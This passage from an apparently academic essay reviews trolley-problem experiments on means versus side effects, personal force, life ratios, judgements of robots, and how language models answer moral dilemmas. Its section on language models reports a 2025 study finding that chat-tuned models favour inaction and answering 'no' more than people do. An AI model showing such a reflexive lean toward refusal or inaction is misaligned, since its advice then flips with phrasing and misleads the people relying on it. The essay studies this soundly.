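Touching the victim may not be what makes Footbridge seem so bad. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, compared four ways of getting a man off the bridge: pushing him by hand, pushing him with a pole, opening a trap door with a switch beside him, and opening it by remote control. Ratings for the hand and the pole did not differ significantly, and neither did ratings for the near and the distant switch. But people judged the pole worse than the nearby switch, by 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers concluded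 that what matters is *personal force*, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. (Distance may matter after all. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, describes a newer finding that people are less willing to sacrifice someone who feels physically close.)

In all four versions the man's body stops the trolley, so the doctrine treats them alike. A second experiment, with 366 people, separately varied personal force and whether the victim was used as a means. Two of its cases were Loop and Loop with a heavy weight behind the man. In the other two, the agent must cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in the way. In one version, the agent must run to get there in time, which will knock the man off as a side effect. In the other, the agent deliberately pushes him out of the way. Only the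 deliberate push received lower ratings than the rest. Ratings for Loop and its variant did not differ significantly, so in this experiment using someone seemed to matter only when combined with personal force. Greene and colleagues attribute Hauser's 16-point gap to wording, because his version of Loop called the man himself a "heavy object" and the comparison case did not.

This evidence against the doctrine is weaker than it looks. Only 152 people judged Loop and 74 its variant. With groups this small, a test would detect a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about three times in ten, although it would detect one of 0.41, Feltz and May's average, about eight times in ten. When Greene and colleagues reanalysed the 19 harmful actions in Cushman's data, the means cases scored 0.67 points lower than the side-effect cases when personal force was absent, and 1.61 points lower when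 it was present. The deliberate push is also an odd example of a means. The agent needs the man out of the way but does not need him to fall, so on a strict reading his death is a side effect. The push fits Quinn's idea of direct agency better. Greene and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that one could say the same of the standard footbridge case.

The experiments suggest that using someone has a modest effect on moral judgments on its own and a larger one when the agent also shoves him. If a modeller set the penalty for using people from the gap between Switch and Footbridge, it would include the effect of the shove, and the calculus would apply that extra amount to a machine that only operates switches.

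Feltz and May also suggest that physical contact might simply help people notice that the agent is using someone, much as open eyes help them notice that something is red. The higher penalty would then be more reasonable, because Footbridge would show the full strength of people's objection to using someone, while cases without contact would understate it. The studies they combined cannot settle whether this is right, or whether people are instead reacting to a typical act of violence, in which using someone is one element.

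Even a precise measurement of the effect would not settle how to represent it. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) points out that people may find a harm less acceptable because they feel more strongly that it is wrong, because saving the others appeals to them less, or both. In a scored model, the first would be a larger penalty and the second a smaller benefit. These would give different verdicts once the number of people in danger changed.

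### How many lives justify a killing

Most of these experiments set one life against five, so they cannot distinguish people who would never use someone as a means from people who would do so to save a hundred lives. Nelkin and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that varied the numbers. In its scenario, Harry has a plan to save people from a terrorist attack, but it works only if one or more bystanders are killed. When the plan would kill 99 people to save 100, most participants were confident that Harry should not go ahead. They were about evenly split over killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save a hundred.

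In a follow-up, participants gave nearly identical answers about killing 1 person to save 2, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200. They therefore seem to respond to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, not the difference.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's proportionality condition, taken alone, compares the net benefit with a fixed amount. It treats killing 99 to save 100 the same as killing one to save two, because each has a net benefit of one life. It is easier to meet when 100 die to save 200, because the net benefit is then 100 lives. The participants did the opposite in both comparisons. A penalty for each person used fits their answers better, because its verdict stays the same when the numbers killed and saved both double.

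The results also conflict with the formula that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted to judgements about Hank. Under that formula, approval of an intended killing stays below about 21% however many lives it saves, but most people endorsed Harry's plan when it saved a hundred lives, even though it requires the bystander's death. Participants may not each have a threshold, since the average would still rise with the ratio if some refused at any number and others accepted two lives for one.

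Nelkin and colleagues found that the ratio of people saved to people killed also matters under uncertainty. They asked about a rocket that would destroy a missile heading for a group of people but might kill others. Answers depended on the expected number saved divided by the expected number killed, and a 1% chance of killing a hundred people counted about the same as the certain death of one. Huemer's proposal to give violations finite weights would produce the same pattern, but a cutoff on the probability of killing someone would not.

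### Judgements about robots

Nearly all these experiments are about what a person may do, but in 2015 Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and others compared a human repairman with a repair robot in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash unless the repairman or robot diverts it towards a single miner. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, by Scheutz and Malle, reports the figures from that experiment and from a follow-up with 199 people. In the follow-up, the story made clear that hitting the single miner would slow the train, so his death was a means of saving the four. The table gives the percentage of people who called each decision morally wrong.

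| Version | Human diverts | Human does nothing | Robot diverts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, death as a side effect | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Follow-up, death as a means | 39% | 14% | 33% | 18% |

In the first version, people wanted the robot to act and were much less sure that the man should. In the second, they judged the robot and the man about equally. One could conclude that people expect machines to save the larger number unless that requires using someone as a means, which would suit a designer who wanted to build the doctrine into a robot.

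But the human figures do not fit that explanation. Fewer people condemned the repairman when he used the miner than when the death was a side effect, the opposite of what the doctrine predicts. Only about 50 people judged each decision in the follow-up, so a ten-point difference could easily be chance. Scheutz and Malle add that some readers may have taken the first version for a means case, and that the second referred more to lives "saved". They suggest repeating the experiment with a story in which the death is plainly a side effect.

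Later experiments mostly concern blame. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reported three studies in which people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person to save four, but blamed humans more for the sacrifice. Their judgments of robots that looked human were closer to their judgments of humans. In the 2015 experiment, by contrast, people blamed the robot somewhat more for acting, though the difference was smaller than for the man. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) found that people applied the same norms to humans and artificial agents in a national security dilemma but blamed them to different degrees.

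If people blame a robot less for killing, they may think the act was permissible or that a robot is not the kind of thing that deserves much blame. Only the first reason would justify giving the robot a more permissive rule.

People also do not always want robots to be utilitarian, though that is the common summary. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which a robot had to choose whom to rescue and could not do nothing. Participants judged the robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it. A planner that only counted lives would rescue the two. Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility term or Sweeney's blame weights could lead a planner to rescue the innocent victim, but the doctrine's four conditions do not include fault.

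### Language models

A language model gives moral verdicts without any list of weights or conditions that an engineer could inspect, so researchers have to vary the questions to find out what affects its answers. Switch and Footbridge are poor test questions because a model's training text is full of discussions of them. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used causal templates to generate a collection of new dilemmas called OffTheRails. Each of its 50 scenarios has eight versions, which vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and whether it results from acting or from failing to act.

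In one study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged a set of moral dilemmas, and people judged some of the same ones. Both the people and the models rated conduct as less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and also when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference.

The two models, now several generations old, thus responded to the distinction in the direction the doctrine predicts. But they may not have worked out the causal structure themselves, because a story in which a harm is a means normally has to explain that the rescue depends on the harm. A model could react to that explanation as a program reacts to the label "iKill".

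A later comparison did find a strong preference for inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative US sample of 285 people. Where a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did. In a second study, with 474 participants, most of the models, but not the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so the models' advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way. By comparing models before and after fine-tuning, the researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

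A model biased towards inaction will refuse to push the man in Footbridge even if it gives no weight to whether anyone is used as a means. This matches the doctrine only by accident, because the model will also refuse to turn the trolley in Switch, which the doctrine permits. A model biased towards answering "no" can reject both options in Footbridge if it is asked separately whether the bystander may push the man and whether she may leave the five to die. Bonnemains and colleagues' program also rejects both options, but a reader can find the reason in its rules.

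People are sensitive to wording too. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combines 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same choice in terms of gains or losses, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different people saw each description, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. That is at least as large as Feltz and May's estimate of 0.41 for the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect when there is no personal contact. An experimenter who changes a death from a side effect to a means and also rewrites the sentence about survivors could therefore get a false result from people or language models. Researchers testing language models would also need to ask each question in both directions and repeat the test on current models, since fine-tuning changes from one release to the next.

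### Many principles, few cases

A person or model might give the standard verdicts consistently, however the question is phrased, without following the doctrine. In *A Review and Systematization of the Trolley Problem*, Bruers and Braeckman (2013) collect seventeen proposed explanations of trolley judgements. They call six of these algorithmic, because each gives a definite procedure, and arrange the six in three pairs.

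The "mere means" accounts forbid an act if the rescue would be impossible without the victim's presence. The "same threat" accounts allow the agent to redirect an existing danger, but not to create a new one or send a victim into its path. The "causal chain" accounts allow a harm only if, roughly, the five are safe before it happens. All three permit Switch and forbid Footbridge. Bruers and Braeckman therefore apply them to further cases:

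- *Loop with a stone*: a stone behind the man on the looping track stops the trolley.
- *Truck*: the agent blocks the trolley by pushing a truck onto the rails, which kills the truck's passenger.
- *Rockslide*: the diverted trolley hits a rock, which slides onto a bystander.
- *Platform*: the agent moves the platform on which the five are standing, which knocks someone onto an electric cable.
- *Avalanche*: the man on the looping track is too light to stop the trolley. An avalanche would stop it, but he controls a barrier against avalanches, and the agent can start one only after he is dead.

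The first three columns of verdicts below are theirs, with question marks where they are unsure. The last column applies the strict doctrine.

| Case | Mere means | Same threat | Causal chain | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Footbridge | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden? | forbidden |
| Loop | forbidden | permitted | forbidden? | disputed |
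| Loop with a stone | permitted | permitted | forbidden? | permitted |
| Truck | permitted | forbidden | forbidden? | permitted |
| Rockslide | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Platform | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Avalanche | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

Avalanche is the only case that separates the doctrine from the mere means account. The rescue does not require the man, who is only an obstacle to it, but it does require his death. The case also separates two of the formal definitions of a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test removes the man from the story. The avalanche can still save the five, so his death counts as a side effect. In HERA's test, he stays in the story but survives. The five then die, so his death counts as a means.

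Verdicts on Truck and Avalanche would together distinguish all four accounts. The mere means account permits both, the causal chain account forbids both, the doctrine permits only Truck, and the same threat account permits only Avalanche. An experimenter would need about 140 people for each case to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as Hauser's in Loop. Formal modellers could also run both cases on their programs.

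Seven of the other explanations depend partly on psychology. Bruers and Braeckman include the doctrine of double effect in this group because it refers to what the agent intends. They also include Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which differs from the strict doctrine on the Loop case. Another explanation is that people fear the plan will fail, because a man's body might not stop a trolley and then six people would die. Greene and colleagues tested for this by asking participants what would really happen. People who expected a worse outcome than the story described gave lower ratings, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

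Peter Unger suggested that people see the workmen on the tracks as sharing a problem and the man on the bridge as an outsider to it. An experimenter could test this by running a side track over the bridge and standing the man on it. His body would still be the means of stopping the trolley, so if more people approved of pushing him, grouping would explain part of the difference.

Bruers and Braeckman reject the last four explanations, including the distinction between doing and allowing, as "invalid" because these explanations forbid the agent to act in every case. They criticise Thomson's later view for the same result. These principles cannot explain why most people permit Switch. But if Thomson is right that the bystander should let the five die, then the majority is mistaken, and so is a principle that fits its answers.

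### From what people judge to what a machine should do

A machine that followed the majority would lose the distinction between means and side effect. In Hauser's Loop pair, 56% approved when the death was a means and 72% when it was a side effect. Both are majorities, so the machine would act in both cases. With Awad's averages, it would also push the man off the footbridge, by a margin of one percentage point. To preserve the distinction, a modeller would have to treat approval as a matter of degree and choose a cutoff. A cutoff of 60% would forbid acting in the Loop case where the death is a means, while a cutoff of 50% would permit it.

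Defenders of the doctrine usually rely on reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust judgements about cases and general principles until the two fit together. They treat common judgements as evidence, but may discount those that turn out to depend on something irrelevant. Few people would say that a killing is worse because the killer used his own muscles, so a modeller may leave personal force out of the calculus.

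People's reactions to personal force and to harm used as a means seem to be entangled. Greene and colleagues ask whether philosophers who rest the doctrine on intuition will bless its "shotgun marriage to a normatively ugly bride", personal force. A defender can answer that a smaller means effect remains without personal force, and that Quinn's claim against being used gives a reason for it. This answer depends on Quinn's argument because the survey figures cannot show that the effect is morally relevant.

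Designers have a different reason to care about common judgements. People who share roads, hospitals and workplaces with a machine may reasonably want it to follow rules that they can accept and predict. This argument rests on consent, so it would hold even if the majority were wrong about ethics. But it requires evidence about how people judge machines, and the evidence on robots that harm someone as a means comes largely from one story about a mine. It would also commit designers to following public opinion where it conflicts with the doctrine. If most people think that Harry should kill a bystander to save a hundred others, a machine built to be acceptable to them would do the same, which the strict doctrine forbids.
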